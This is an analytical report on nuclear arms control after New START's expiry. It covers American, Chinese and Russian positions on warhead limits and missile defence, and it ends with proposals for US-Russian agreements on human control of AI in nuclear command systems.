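For decades American planners had treated China as a "lesser included case", assuming that a force large enough for Russia would also be large enough for China. In 2023 a bipartisan commission, which Congress had asked to review the country's nuclear forces, concluded that this would no longer work. Rose Gottemoeller (2025), who had served on the commission, quoted its call for a force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both" in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an “Arms Race 2.0”*.

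The growth of China's arsenal explains the change. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020. By March 2026 it was over 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected more than 1,000 by 2030. A 2022 Pentagon report projected 1,500 by 2035. Both projections imply an increase of about 100 warheads a year from now on. Independent estimates rose by 90 between 2023 and 2024, so the Pentagon is assuming that China will keep building at roughly its recent pace. At that pace, China would have about as many warheads in 2035 as New START allowed the United States to deploy. It would need about thirty years to match the whole American stockpile, including the warheads in storage.

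The administration's main fear is having to deter Russia and China at the same time. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that Russia might see an American crisis in Asia as a chance to act in Europe, and that China might do the reverse (statement reproduced in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation*, 2026). Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, published by the same institute, adds that North Korea and Iran might also exploit such a crisis. He argues that a force with enough in reserve for one crisis might have nothing to spare in several at once.

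In this view, a cap with Moscow bases American limits on Russia alone and leaves China free to build up. Critics of an extension also argued that it would show Beijing that China could keep building and refuse talks without consequences.

The commission listed many ways to enlarge the force. The United States could add warheads to its existing missiles, put several warheads on each Sentinel missile, or buy more bombers, cruise missiles and Columbia-class submarines. The commissioners also suggested studying whether some future land-based missiles could travel on roads, as many of Russia's do. They did not estimate the cost, but Kimball thinks such changes would add hundreds of billions of dollars to the modernisation programme.

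### Counting targets

Whether the United States needs more warheads to face two rivals depends on what the warheads are for. American war plans have long included a mission called damage limitation, which means destroying as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible so that fewer can hit the United States. This is a form of counterforce, and it requires more American warheads as the number of enemy targets grows.

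China's new silos show how quickly the number of warheads needed can grow. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that China was building 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles and up to 50 for liquid-fuelled ones. If planners assigned two warheads to each silo, to allow for misses and breakdowns, they would need up to 740 for China's silos alone, about 44 per cent of the long-range warheads the United States now deploys. Many of the silos appear to be empty, but planners would have to aim at all of them unless they knew which ones held missiles on the day of the attack.

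If the United States might have to fight either China or Russia and still deter the other, its planners have to add the two sets of targets together, because a warhead used against a Chinese silo is not available for a Russian one. Kimball says that people who reason this way want 400 to 1,000 more deployed warheads. The rough estimate for China's silos falls within that range.

The other way to size a force is by how much destruction it could inflict after an enemy attacked first. By that standard, another Chinese silo barely changes what the United States needs, because China still has the same number of cities, factories and military headquarters. An Ohio-class submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads, and several at sea could devastate both Russia and China if neither country could find them.

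Speaking for the administration, Kadlec told Congress that the United States did not need to match its two rivals' combined arsenals "warhead for warhead", but did need to be able to impose unacceptable costs on both countries under any circumstances. The present force seems able to do that through retaliation. It may fall short if Kadlec also wants to be able to destroy most of the weapons that either country could fire, which his statement leaves unclear.

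Kimball has two objections to damage limitation. The first is that in an all-out war, each side would be shooting at empty silos and airfields because the other would already have launched. He and his colleague Xiaodon Liang make the second objection in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). They argue that damage limitation gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can reach theirs.

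Supporters of a larger force think superiority is useful even if no one fights an all-out war. They argue that an enemy has less reason to escalate if the United States would have the advantage at every level of a conflict. The Arms Control Association (2026) described this view in an August newsletter and called it untested. That criticism is fair, and it applies equally to most theories about how a nuclear war would go, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought one.

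### Colby's limited options

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, agrees that the United States faces two major nuclear rivals, but he does not conclude that it needs many more long-range warheads. On 5 August 2026, he spoke about a review of American nuclear plans at Strategic Command's annual conference in Omaha. The Pentagon does not intend to publish the review, and Colby said he had no change of policy to announce. *Breaking Defense* obtained a recording of the speech for its article *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

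Colby said he feared a regional war more than a massive surprise attack on the United States. A conventional war might lead one side to use a few nuclear weapons locally, and the fighting could then spread. Leaders might have very little time to make decisions. According to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, he warned that one side could mistake a limited military move for the start of an all-out attack and respond on a much larger scale.

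Colby (2026) had set out the reasoning in May in a speech to the National War College, *The Logic of America’s Defense Strategy*. He argued that in a war close to an adversary's own territory, the adversary may well care more about the outcome than the United States does. A president would then be unlikely to risk American cities by launching a massive attack, and because the adversary would know this, the threat would not deter it. Colby therefore wants smaller nuclear options that a president might be willing to use, in the hope that an adversary will believe in them and be deterred. The Heritage Foundation (2026) makes a similar case for buying more shorter-range weapons.

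The United States already has B61 bombs for aircraft and a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. Senators on the Armed Services Committee want new air-launched and ground-launched weapons in addition to the planned sea-launched cruise missile. Correll told reporters that a wider variety of such weapons would make an adversary less likely to use its own.

Colby was much vaguer about long-range forces. Liang reported that Colby acknowledged neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" while both had nuclear arsenals. This came close to admitting that neither country could disarm the other, which American governments have generally refused to say about China. NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. But neither Colby nor Correll said whether the deployed long-range force would grow to keep up with the number of targets in Russia and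 China. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment took the speech to mean that the administration was putting off the problem of limiting damage from both countries at once.

His plan has drawn objections from both sides. A congressional staff member told NBC it was hard to imagine a study further from Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent great again. Supporters of nuclear superiority think threats of limited use are credible only if the United States would also win at the next level of escalation. Kimball and Liang would welcome an end to damage limitation, which they think would leave no good argument for a larger long-range force. But they oppose the smaller weapons because nobody can guarantee that a nuclear war would stay small.

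New START never covered shorter-range weapons, so the United States could in principle accept Kimball's limits on long-range warheads and still build the shorter-range weapons Colby wants. But building more of them would probably make it harder to persuade Russia to limit its own.

### Why China refuses

China has refused to join reduction talks with the United States and Russia since Trump first asked it to. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, repeated the refusal on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. He said China would not take part "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale as theirs, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia should first cut their arsenals to levels comparable with China's.

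The American stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and the Russian stockpile is about seven times the size of China's. Equal limits at today's Chinese level would require the United States and Russia to give up more than 80 per cent of their stockpiles. Equal limits near the American or Russian level would allow China to multiply its arsenal. A treaty that kept each country's present share would commit China to remaining far behind. China has little to gain from any of these arrangements while it is still building up its arsenal.

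Adding China also makes the deal less attractive to Russia. In an interview for *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the Russian Defence Ministry's treaty department, said that if China joined, Britain and France should too. He also pointed out that the countries do not all deter one another. Russia aims its nuclear threats at the Western powers and has no quarrel with China, while China is concerned about India as well as the United States.

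American officials and outside experts disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. Kadlec believes Beijing wants a larger arsenal because it might frighten the United States into staying out if China attacked Taiwan. Devyatkin, citing the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin, thinks China is at least partly trying to make sure that some of its weapons would survive an American attack and get through American missile defences. Both explanations could be true, because a secure retaliatory force would protect China from attack and also make the United States more cautious about defending Taiwan.

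China has been more willing to talk to the United States alone than to join three-way talks with Russia. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss arms control, but they did not follow it up. Kimball thinks Trump's first attempt at three-way talks discouraged the Chinese. In 2020 the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, set out small Chinese flags at a table for delegates who had not agreed to come. Kimball said in March 2026 that the second Trump administration had not made Beijing any formal proposal for talks. He would prefer Washington to negotiate with Moscow and Beijing separately.

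Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly suggested that China would not discuss warhead numbers but might talk about weapons in space or the risks of AI in a crisis. Trump was more hopeful after he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen that November. He said that Xi agreed with the idea of limiting nuclear weapons but that an agreement would be very hard to reach, according to Dunya News' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026).

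Insisting on a treaty that includes China therefore means having no treaty for now. Some supporters of a larger force would accept that, since it leaves the United States free to expand its arsenal. It is a bigger problem for Trump, who says he wants fewer nuclear weapons.

### Gottemoeller's middle course

In her testimony of 10 December 2025, Gottemoeller combined parts of both positions. She accepted that China might deploy 1,500 warheads by 2035 and that the United States should prepare for it, but she also wanted Washington to accept Putin's offer. She thought the United States could do both because the Chinese threat would not arrive until the mid-2030s, which left time to prepare.

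Her first priority was to finish the modernisation programme already under way. She warned against adding new requirements, because changes could delay Sentinel and the Columbia submarines. By the time China reached 1,500 warheads, those programmes would be nearly complete, freeing money for anything else the United States needed.

She also argued that if China deployed all 1,500 warheads, it would have none left in storage, while the United States could still load more onto its bombers and missiles. Even if China somehow built another 1,000 by 2035, it would still have fewer than the United States. She wanted the Pentagon to prepare to load the extra warheads and praised the work it had begun, but she saw no need to load them yet.

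A year of limits on Russia would help with those preparations. The commission had found that Russia's newer missiles could carry many more warheads and that its factories had spare capacity to make them. Gottemoeller did not want American planners to have to deal with a Russian build-up in 2026 while they were still preparing for a Chinese one in the 2030s.

She also tried to improve on Putin's terms by proposing that Russia and the United States resume inspections, notifications and data exchanges for the last two months of the treaty. Each would then have begun the year of informal limits with a recent and reliable picture of the other's forces. This would have helped with the main weakness of an unverified promise, although the information would have gone out of date during the year.

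She suggested smaller steps for China than warhead limits. Beijing could agree not to undermine the New START caps, join a ban on weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit before coming down, and set up a centre for routine messages about nuclear risks, like the one linking Washington and Moscow. She thought Xi might be interested. He had agreed to meet Trump, and a Chinese policy paper in November 2025 had spoken of exploring nuclear "transparency", which Beijing had long avoided. Chinese experts had also begun to explain their country's build-up in unofficial meetings.

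The administration did not take her advice on the caps. Before the Shenzhen summit she suggested a looser framework in which all three countries would commit to disarmament talks without numbers or deadlines. The leaders promised even less, only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Her plan would have carried very little risk for Washington. If China had kept building and Russia had cheated, the United States would have lost a year in which she did not think it needed to upload warheads anyway. It is harder to judge how Moscow would have interpreted the preparations, because reopened launch tubes and trained loading crews look much the same whether a government intends to use them next year or in 2035.

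### The facts in dispute

The camps disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept in defending allies, and partly about the current situation and what would happen next.

Kimball estimates that the number of Chinese warheads that could reach the United States today is in the low hundreds, because so many silos look empty. The Pentagon emphasises the full total of more than 600 and expects most of the force to be able to reach the United States by 2030. These estimates are compatible, since Kimball is describing the present and the Pentagon is forecasting. Satellite photographs of crews loading missiles into the new silos would be strong evidence for the Pentagon's forecast.

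Russia's ability to upload warheads is also uncertain. People who favour a build-up often stress how much spare capacity Russia's warhead factories have. If they are right, Russia could expand its arsenal quickly, and a cap would be worth more to Washington than they acknowledge. If Russia can add only the long-range warheads that independent analysts count in storage, a cap would restrain the United States more than Russia.

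Kimball predicts that China would build faster if the United States put more warheads on its existing missiles. Rubio's supporters can answer that China roughly tripled its arsenal after 2020 while the United States stayed under the New START caps. That record makes it hard to blame China's growth on American warhead numbers, but China may still have been responding to American missile defences and conventional weapons, which the treaty did not limit.

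Nobody has good evidence about what would persuade China to negotiate. Kimball thinks that joint American and Russian restraint would put pressure on Beijing to freeze its own force, but fifteen years of New START did not have that effect. The other camp hopes that China will negotiate once it sees that refusing would leave it worse off. China has not changed its position in the first ten months without a treaty, but this has been a weak test so far because the United States has prepared to upload warheads without beginning a large build-up.

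The camps also differ on whether the United States could carry out a large build-up. When Devyatkin wrote his brief, the agency that makes American warheads was already running seven modernisation programmes, and the Sentinel missile was far over budget. Loading stored warheads onto submarines would be fairly cheap and quick, but building more submarines would require the same shipyards and workers that are already late with the first Columbia-class submarine.

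## The Russian position: one bargain covering missile defence, conventional weapons and new technology

Russian officials start with what kinds of weapon a new treaty should cover, whereas American arguments have mostly concerned the number of warheads and the absence of China. Russian officials maintain that limits on long-range nuclear warheads make sense only alongside limits on missile defences, on conventional weapons that could destroy Russian missiles, and on weapons in space. They also want British and French nuclear forces to count.

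### The "security equation"

Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who handles arms control, calls this broader bargain a "strategic equation" or "security equation". Ryabkov (2021) said in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at a briefing* that it would cover every weapon, nuclear or not, offensive or defensive, that can perform a strategic task. His main concern was a first counterforce strike that would destroy or weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. The equation would therefore include both a conventional cruise missile that could destroy a silo and an interceptor that could stop a missile fired in reply.

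Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 supports his point about conventional weapons. But an agreement between Moscow and Washington would not have prevented the attack, because Ukraine would not have been a party.

Ryabkov suggested a package of linked agreements, rather than one treaty covering everything, and some of the agreements could have a different legal status from others. Because they would be linked, Washington could not get the warhead limits it wants and leave missile defence for later. Two months earlier, Ryabkov (2020), in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s remarks*, had told a meeting of Russian and American specialists that arms control consists of deals, and that it was "totally unrealistic" to expect one side to give away its interests for nothing.

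The word "equation" overstates the proposal's precision, since Ryabkov did not say in either speech how many interceptors or cruise missiles he would treat as equal to a warhead. His definitions also tend to favour Russia. In 2020 he proposed that the two sides begin by identifying the weapons that threaten each other's national territory. Taken literally, this test would include the roughly 100 American bombs in Europe, because they can reach Russia. It would leave out most of Russia's shorter-range warheads, the category in which Russia has its largest lead, because they cannot reach the United States.

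His preference for limiting only deployed warheads is more even-handed, because it would exempt both Russia's stored shorter-range weapons and America's larger reserve of long-range warheads.

Ryabkov has not narrowed his demands since the treaty expired. The day after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, he told reporters it would be "rash" to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ. But a broad agenda has drawbacks. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) argued that missile defence, precision weapons, space and cyber threats had drawn public attention away from US-Russian nuclear relations just as those relations were becoming more dangerous. Ryabkov's plan would also make warhead limits, which the two governments have the most experience of negotiating,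 wait for the hardest parts of the package.

### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend only two sites against long-range missiles, and a later amendment reduced that to one site with 100 interceptors. The reasoning was that a national shield could make a first strike more tempting, because an attacker could destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground and the shield would then have to stop only the few that remained.

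President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty. He said it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

Ryabkov traces the present trouble to the withdrawal. In 2020 he argued that there had been no political or legal limits on missile defence since then, and that this had led to a new generation of weapons designed to preserve deterrence. He also objected to American plans to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, which the Pentagon can describe as missile defence but which the target country would see as a counterforce attack.

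Existing American defences are far too small to protect the country from a full Russian attack. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to use against long-range missiles. Even if every one worked, they would stop fewer than 3 per cent of the roughly 1,600 warheads on Russia's deployed long-range missiles. Moscow worries more about what would happen after an American first strike. If such a strike destroyed 95 per cent of those warheads, about 80 would remain, and 44 perfect interceptors could stop more than half of them. Neither assumption is realistic, since interceptors often miss and Russia has missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard to find and destroy. But a larger defence could stop the same share of the surviving warheads after a less successful first strike. The Congressional Budget Office's version of Golden Dome has 7,800 interceptors in space.

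This part of the Russian case does not depend on Moscow's motives. American governments accepted the same reasoning for thirty years, and the two countries again acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons in New START's preamble. But they set no ceiling on defences, and they agreed that existing defences did not undermine either side's missiles. When the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry, in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), accused Washington of missile defence activity "contrary to" that link. This is a reasonable warning about future American defences, but it is a weak argument that the United States had broken the treaty.

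Golden Dome has made the issue more urgent for Moscow. When Putin offered to keep to the New START caps, he said American preparations to put interceptors in space could upset the balance, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* reported. A year later, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said American plans for weapons in orbit endangered talks on a successor treaty, according to the Izvestia newspaper article *Атомный разрыв* (Фенин, 2026).

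Russia's 2020 proposals included limits on the number and location of each side's missile defences. Location limits can keep ground-based interceptors away from Russia's borders, but not satellites, which circle the Earth. To restrict satellites, Moscow would need a numerical limit or the ban on weapons in space that it also proposed. Either would require Trump to give up much of the missile shield he ordered.

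Ryabkov has also said that Russia can manage without a deal. In December 2025 he called its security "fully guaranteed", even against current American missile defence programmes (TASS, *Russia's advanced weapons show its resolve to protect itself*, 2025). He said Russia's response did not have to mirror Golden Dome and would not repeat the Soviet Union's unhappy attempt to counter the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a missile shield. He pointed to Burevestnik and Poseidon, which he said had already passed their trials. A year later Russia was still testing both. If they work as he claims, Russia has much less reason to insist on limits to American defences. Its insistence suggests that it is less sure of these weapons than he implied, or would prefer not to pay for them.

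### Counting Britain and France

In January 2026, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov gave the official reason for including Britain and France. He said they and the United States have obligations to one another as NATO allies, so Russia has to consider their weapons when it assesses the American threat (TASS, *Russia considers British, French arsenals in nuclear security matters*, 2026).

Britain and France each have between 250 and 300 warheads, according to StratNews Global's *Kremlin Calls For Inclusion Of British, French Arsenals In Nuclear Disarmament Talks*. Their combined total is about 15 per cent of the American stockpile, but a third or more of New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The two arsenals would therefore matter considerably if a new treaty set one ceiling for Russia and another for all of NATO. Lavrov's argument fits Britain better than France, because Britain arms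 its submarines with American-made missiles and assigns them to NATO's defence, while France builds its own missiles and stays out of NATO's nuclear planning.

Some Russian supporters of the demand overstate the case for it. Alexei Meshkov, a senator and former ambassador to Paris, said that French and British arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs (Алешин, 2026, *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*). In fact, both arsenals shrank for most of that period. France had about 540 warheads in the early 1990s and fewer than 300 by 2025, and Britain also made large cuts before it raised its ceiling in 2021.

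Gatilov's complaints about recent changes are better founded. He accused both countries of enlarging their forces without the openness they used to favour (Колиниченко, 2026, *Гатилов*). The article also noted that President Emmanuel Macron began a project in March 2026 to involve other European countries in French nuclear deterrence.

France answers that strategic arms control is for the countries with the largest arsenals. The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) blamed Russia for the treaty's end and offered instead to discuss doctrines and ways to reduce risk among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. China gives much the same reason for staying out of talks, and Russia accepts it. In 2020, when the United States was demanding Chinese participation, Ryabkov criticised the "third country excuse" and said that pressing anyone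 to join was counterproductive, an argument that France and Britain could also use.

The Kremlin has been unclear about when Britain and France would have to join. In September 2025 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia and the United States should talk first and that British and French weapons would come in eventually. By February 2026 he was saying that further discussion without them would "definitely be impossible", as quoted in TASS's *Russia is adamant British, French nuclear arsenals must be counted*. If he meant that Britain and France must agree before talks begin, they could block any Russian-American treaty by refusing. They would not have to attend if Russia would accept a lower American limit to make up for their weapons.

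### Where AI fits

Ryabkov's two speeches and the Foreign Ministry's 2026 statement do not mention artificial intelligence by name. The nearest phrase is "prospective technologies", which Ryabkov listed in 2020 among the factors affecting strategic stability. AI would enter his equation through its effect on other weapons. Software that helped American missiles find Russian mobile launchers, or helped interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys, would make Russia's second-strike force less secure and so meet his definition.

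In 2021 Ryabkov wanted agreements to keep their focus on launchers and delivery vehicles, which inspectors can count. Counting would not detect better software, because installing it on missiles does not change their number. Ryabkov also said that verification methods must match the subject of each agreement, but he did not suggest any that would work for software.

Russian experts have said more about AI on the battlefield. The Washington Post reported that at talks in Geneva in late summer 2026 on weapons that select and attack targets on their own, Russia and the United States effectively blocked work on a binding agreement and got several passages about human control over AI decisions removed. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, replied in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта неожиданная схожесть позиций России и США в военном ИИ* (2026) that the two countries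 were correcting the draft. He said some of the experts involved had tried to add human rights and ethical principles that weakened the text, while Moscow and Washington wanted it to follow the existing laws of war.

He gave two reasons for resisting such additions. The first was that, in the Russian and American view, governments should be the main regulators of military technology. The second was that the laws of war already hold individuals responsible for war crimes, including those committed with the help of AI. He said the people who wrote those laws were very clever and had thought of everything.

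The second reason leaves a gap. Existing law can punish a commander who knowingly sends a drone to attack civilians, but it is much less specific about how thoroughly an army must test the drone's software or how long the drone may search for targets without supervision. Rules on human control could fill that gap, but they would also restrict the kind of drones that Russia is using in Ukraine. Kozyulin's legal argument may be sincere, but Russia also has a strong military reason to oppose such rules. His explanation also shows that Russia is not alone in resisting them, since Washington took the same side.

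### Disagreements in Moscow

Russian officials do not always agree on whether to hold talks. On 20 October 2026 Peskov said that Russia and the United States needed to resume their dialogue on strategic stability. About two hours later Ryabkov told reporters that he did not see the conditions for it, according to *Рябков* (2026), from the state news agency РИА Новости. After the Shenzhen summit Ryabkov said that the leaders' meeting might become "a certain starting point", but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with Washington alone or with China included, as quoted in РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). The difference may simply reflect the two men's jobs, with the Kremlin signalling interest to Trump while the Foreign Ministry holds out for its conditions.

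Ryabkov has also become more pessimistic. In December 2025 he did not think the world was on the verge of a new arms race. By July 2026, with the treaty gone, he was saying that Washington had chosen an arms race, as reported in Ведомости's *Рябков* (2026).

Outside the government, Mikhail Khodarenok, a military commentator and retired colonel, thinks Russia could open talks with the United States but should then bring in every other nuclear power. He told Вести.ру's *Военный эксперт* (2026) that limits should reflect the fact that there are now many more nuclear-armed countries, with much larger forces. The state broadcaster's headline called the two-country format exhausted, which is stronger than what he said. According to Lenta.ru's *В России назвали условие для обсуждения контроля над вооружениями* (2026), Grigory Berdennikov, an ambassador who led Russia's delegation at the nuclear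 test-ban negotiations, went further and called even a three-power format wholly insufficient. Buzhinsky's condition, that Britain and France should join if China does, is milder than either man's position.

Khodarenok's sequence is close to official policy, since in 2020 Ryabkov also named talks among all nuclear-armed states as the ultimate goal. The two differ in practice on whether a first agreement with Washington could take effect before the other states joined. Khodarenok's proposal would allow this, while Peskov's statement of February 2026 seems to rule it out.

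### Replies from Washington and Europe

American and European governments answer that Russia helped to destroy the agreements whose loss it says it regrets. They accuse it of breaking the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by deploying a forbidden cruise missile, and the United States gave this as its reason for leaving the treaty in 2019. In 2021 Ryabkov offered restraint on such missiles, with checks. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy them, saying that the United States was moving similar missiles to Europe and Asia. It has since put one such missile, Oreshnik, into service, and it now proposes to discuss weapons of this kind.

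Western governments also say that Russia tied New START to the war in Ukraine. The Foreign Ministry's statement partly confirms this, describing the 2023 suspension as a response to the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy" as well as to missile defence. The timing suggests that the war was the more important cause. The number of American long-range interceptors had not changed since 2017, but Russia stopped its data exchanges only after it had invaded Ukraine and Western countries were arming Ukraine.

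A narrower Russian complaint is easier to check. In July 2026, Gatilov said the United States had unlawfully removed several dozen launchers from the New START count (Sputnik, *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). The United States had converted submarine tubes and bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, but Russian officials argued for years that the changes were reversible. Congress has now funded work to reopen the submarine tubes, which supports the Russian argument about reversibility but does not prove that the original conversions broke the treaty's rules.

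Accepting Russia's other claims requires more trust in Moscow. Russia proposes to keep weapons out of space, but American officials suspect it of developing a nuclear weapon for use there. It also says it will act responsibly now that no treaty binds it, but outsiders cannot check this. Above all, Ryabkov's bargain depends on Russia giving up something valuable in return for limits on American defences. He has said that Russia would not make one-sided concessions, but he has not said what it would trade. A specific American offer, such as a ceiling on space interceptors in exchange for limits on Russia's shorter-range warheads, would oblige Moscow to say what it would give up.

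## The case for starting with small agreements on AI in nuclear systems

Washington's demand for Chinese participation and Ryabkov's linked package make an early treaty on warhead numbers unlikely. Some researchers conclude that the United States and Russia should start with narrow agreements about AI in nuclear command and control. A project that Perry World House launched in late 2026 takes this view. Its founders doubt that the bilateral treaties of the Cold War can be adapted to three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions. They think agreements on nuclear uses of AI may have better prospects than agreements on other uses of AI or on nuclear weapons in general.

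Marion Messmer, who directs the international security programme at Chatham House, also favours small steps. For *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, Messmer (2026) contacted more than 30 arms control experts in Europe and North America, and ten answered her survey. Most of them thought it would take a crisis to bring Washington and Moscow back to arms control. Ten answers are weak evidence about what Moscow will do, but Messmer has other reasons to doubt that a treaty is near. American strategists are still arguing about how many warheads they need, and sanctions and visa rules keep Russian experts from meeting their Western colleagues. She hopes technical talks and rules of behaviour will preserve enough knowledge and contact for the two governments to negotiate a treaty later.

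### Why AI might be easier

Neither government would gain from a nuclear war started by a software error. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states with and without nuclear weapons worry about the reliability of AI in nuclear command. Washington and Moscow could act on that worry without settling who should have more warheads.

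The proposed steps would also require little of governments, which would not have to dismantle missiles or admit inspectors to submarine bases. Messmer adds that governments are still working out their positions on new technology, which may leave them more room to compromise. It is doubtful whether this applies to Russia, which she reports has shown little interest in discussing such technology among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises.

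Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover uses that are likely to stay unsettled for years. It is responding to the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats to keep up. AI's commercial origins also help, because companies have published some of their standards and testing practices, which diplomats can refer to more easily than secret military programmes.

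The argument about slow absorption applies better to launch procedures than to data analysis, especially if the Pentagon meets Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models. In March 2026 Admiral Correll told Congress that AI was already "integral" to Strategic Command's mission because it helped interpret large streams of data, as Kimball (2026) noted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Diplomats may therefore have less time than Perry World House expects to influence how nuclear staffs use these tools.

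### A human-control pledge

In a human-control pledge, governments promise that a person, not an AI system, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly made such a statement in November 2024. Zhou Bo (2026), a retired Chinese colonel, urged Russia to join them in a *South China Morning Post* article shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Su and colleagues want every nuclear-armed state to make this pledge. The danger is that a government might automate retaliation because it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack or believed its enemy had already automated its own.

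Washington and Moscow already make similar promises separately. In their reports to the 2026 NPT review conference, which Kimball quotes, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, and Russia said that human judgement plays "a decisive role". The Russian wording is looser than the American promise, which covers both the information that reaches the president and the execution of the president's orders. To agree on a joint text, the two governments would have to settle whether an officer who switches on a system such as Perimeter before an attack has made the decision to retaliate.

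Kimball thinks the promise is necessary but too general to prevent every kind of accident. He wants governments to support it with "firebreaks", barriers built into command systems. For example, AI that helps detect an attack would have no physical connection to the equipment that launches missiles, and commanders would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on firebreaks, regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use, and independent audits. It is also developing a list of specific firebreaks with two partner organisations, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*.

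### Keeping cyberattacks away from nuclear command

The two governments could also promise not to break into or disable each other's nuclear command and control systems. A country that lost part of its warning network might conclude that its enemy had disabled it to prepare for a strike, and might launch its own weapons while it still could. AI adds the risk that an automated hacking tool will reach systems its operators did not intend to target.

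In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other participants at a meeting in Rome adopted the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*, which calls for preventing the malicious use of AI in cyberattacks on "critical nuclear infrastructure". Zhou suggests that the United States, Russia and China develop common standards for protecting nuclear command against such attacks. Messmer recommends that American and Russian specialists discuss how each country thinks about cyber operations and space.

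A ban would be hard to write because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, and Kimball says the Pentagon plans to connect their command networks more closely. A ban covering every shared network would require each side to give up many useful wartime targets, while a narrower one would require each side to tell the other which parts matter for nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January under an agreement not to attack them, and Zhou wants the three powers to do the same for sites such as civilian nuclear power stations. Listing power stations reveals little because they are easy to find, but a list of the computers that carry launch orders would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

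### Comparing fears about particular systems

In May 2026 Chatham House suggested that the United States or China share its assessment of a specific AI system and explain how it thought the system could lead to nuclear escalation. The other government could then comment on or correct the assessment.

Washington and Moscow could do the same. Russia might say it fears that American software could combine satellite and drone images to track Russian truck-mounted missiles. American officials could explain what the software does and where Russia had overestimated it. The Americans might ask whether a Poseidon torpedo chooses its own route after launch and whether its operators can call it back. These exchanges would address the danger that one country builds weapons to counter a capability the other does not have.

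Officials would not always want to correct the other side's mistakes, because an exaggerated fear of their weapons can help deter an enemy. They might also deny having a real capability. But even a dishonest exchange would show each side which systems worried the other most.

Some experts already have practice at such conversations. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It ran from January 2022 to December 2024, through almost three years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Experts can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

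### Shared terms and tests

Two governments can sign the same text and understand it differently. A system with a human "in the loop" usually waits for a person to approve an action, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Su and colleagues found that states have not agreed on what these phrases mean, or on which steps towards nuclear use need human control. An agreed glossary would reduce the risk that one government relies on a promise the other does not think it made.

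Such an agreement would not be easy to write. In United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate to debate "forms and degrees of human involvement". The United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* proposes common standards for testing AI in nuclear systems, which would address the danger of armed forces relying on faulty software. The two governments might agree, for instance, that warning software must cope with a broken sensor or false data planted by an enemy. Each country could then run the tests in private. Commercial standards would be a useful start, but no company has had to measure how well its product recognises a real nuclear attack. Su and colleagues point out that there have been few nuclear crises on which to train such a system, and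 testers face the same shortage.

### National reviews of safeguards

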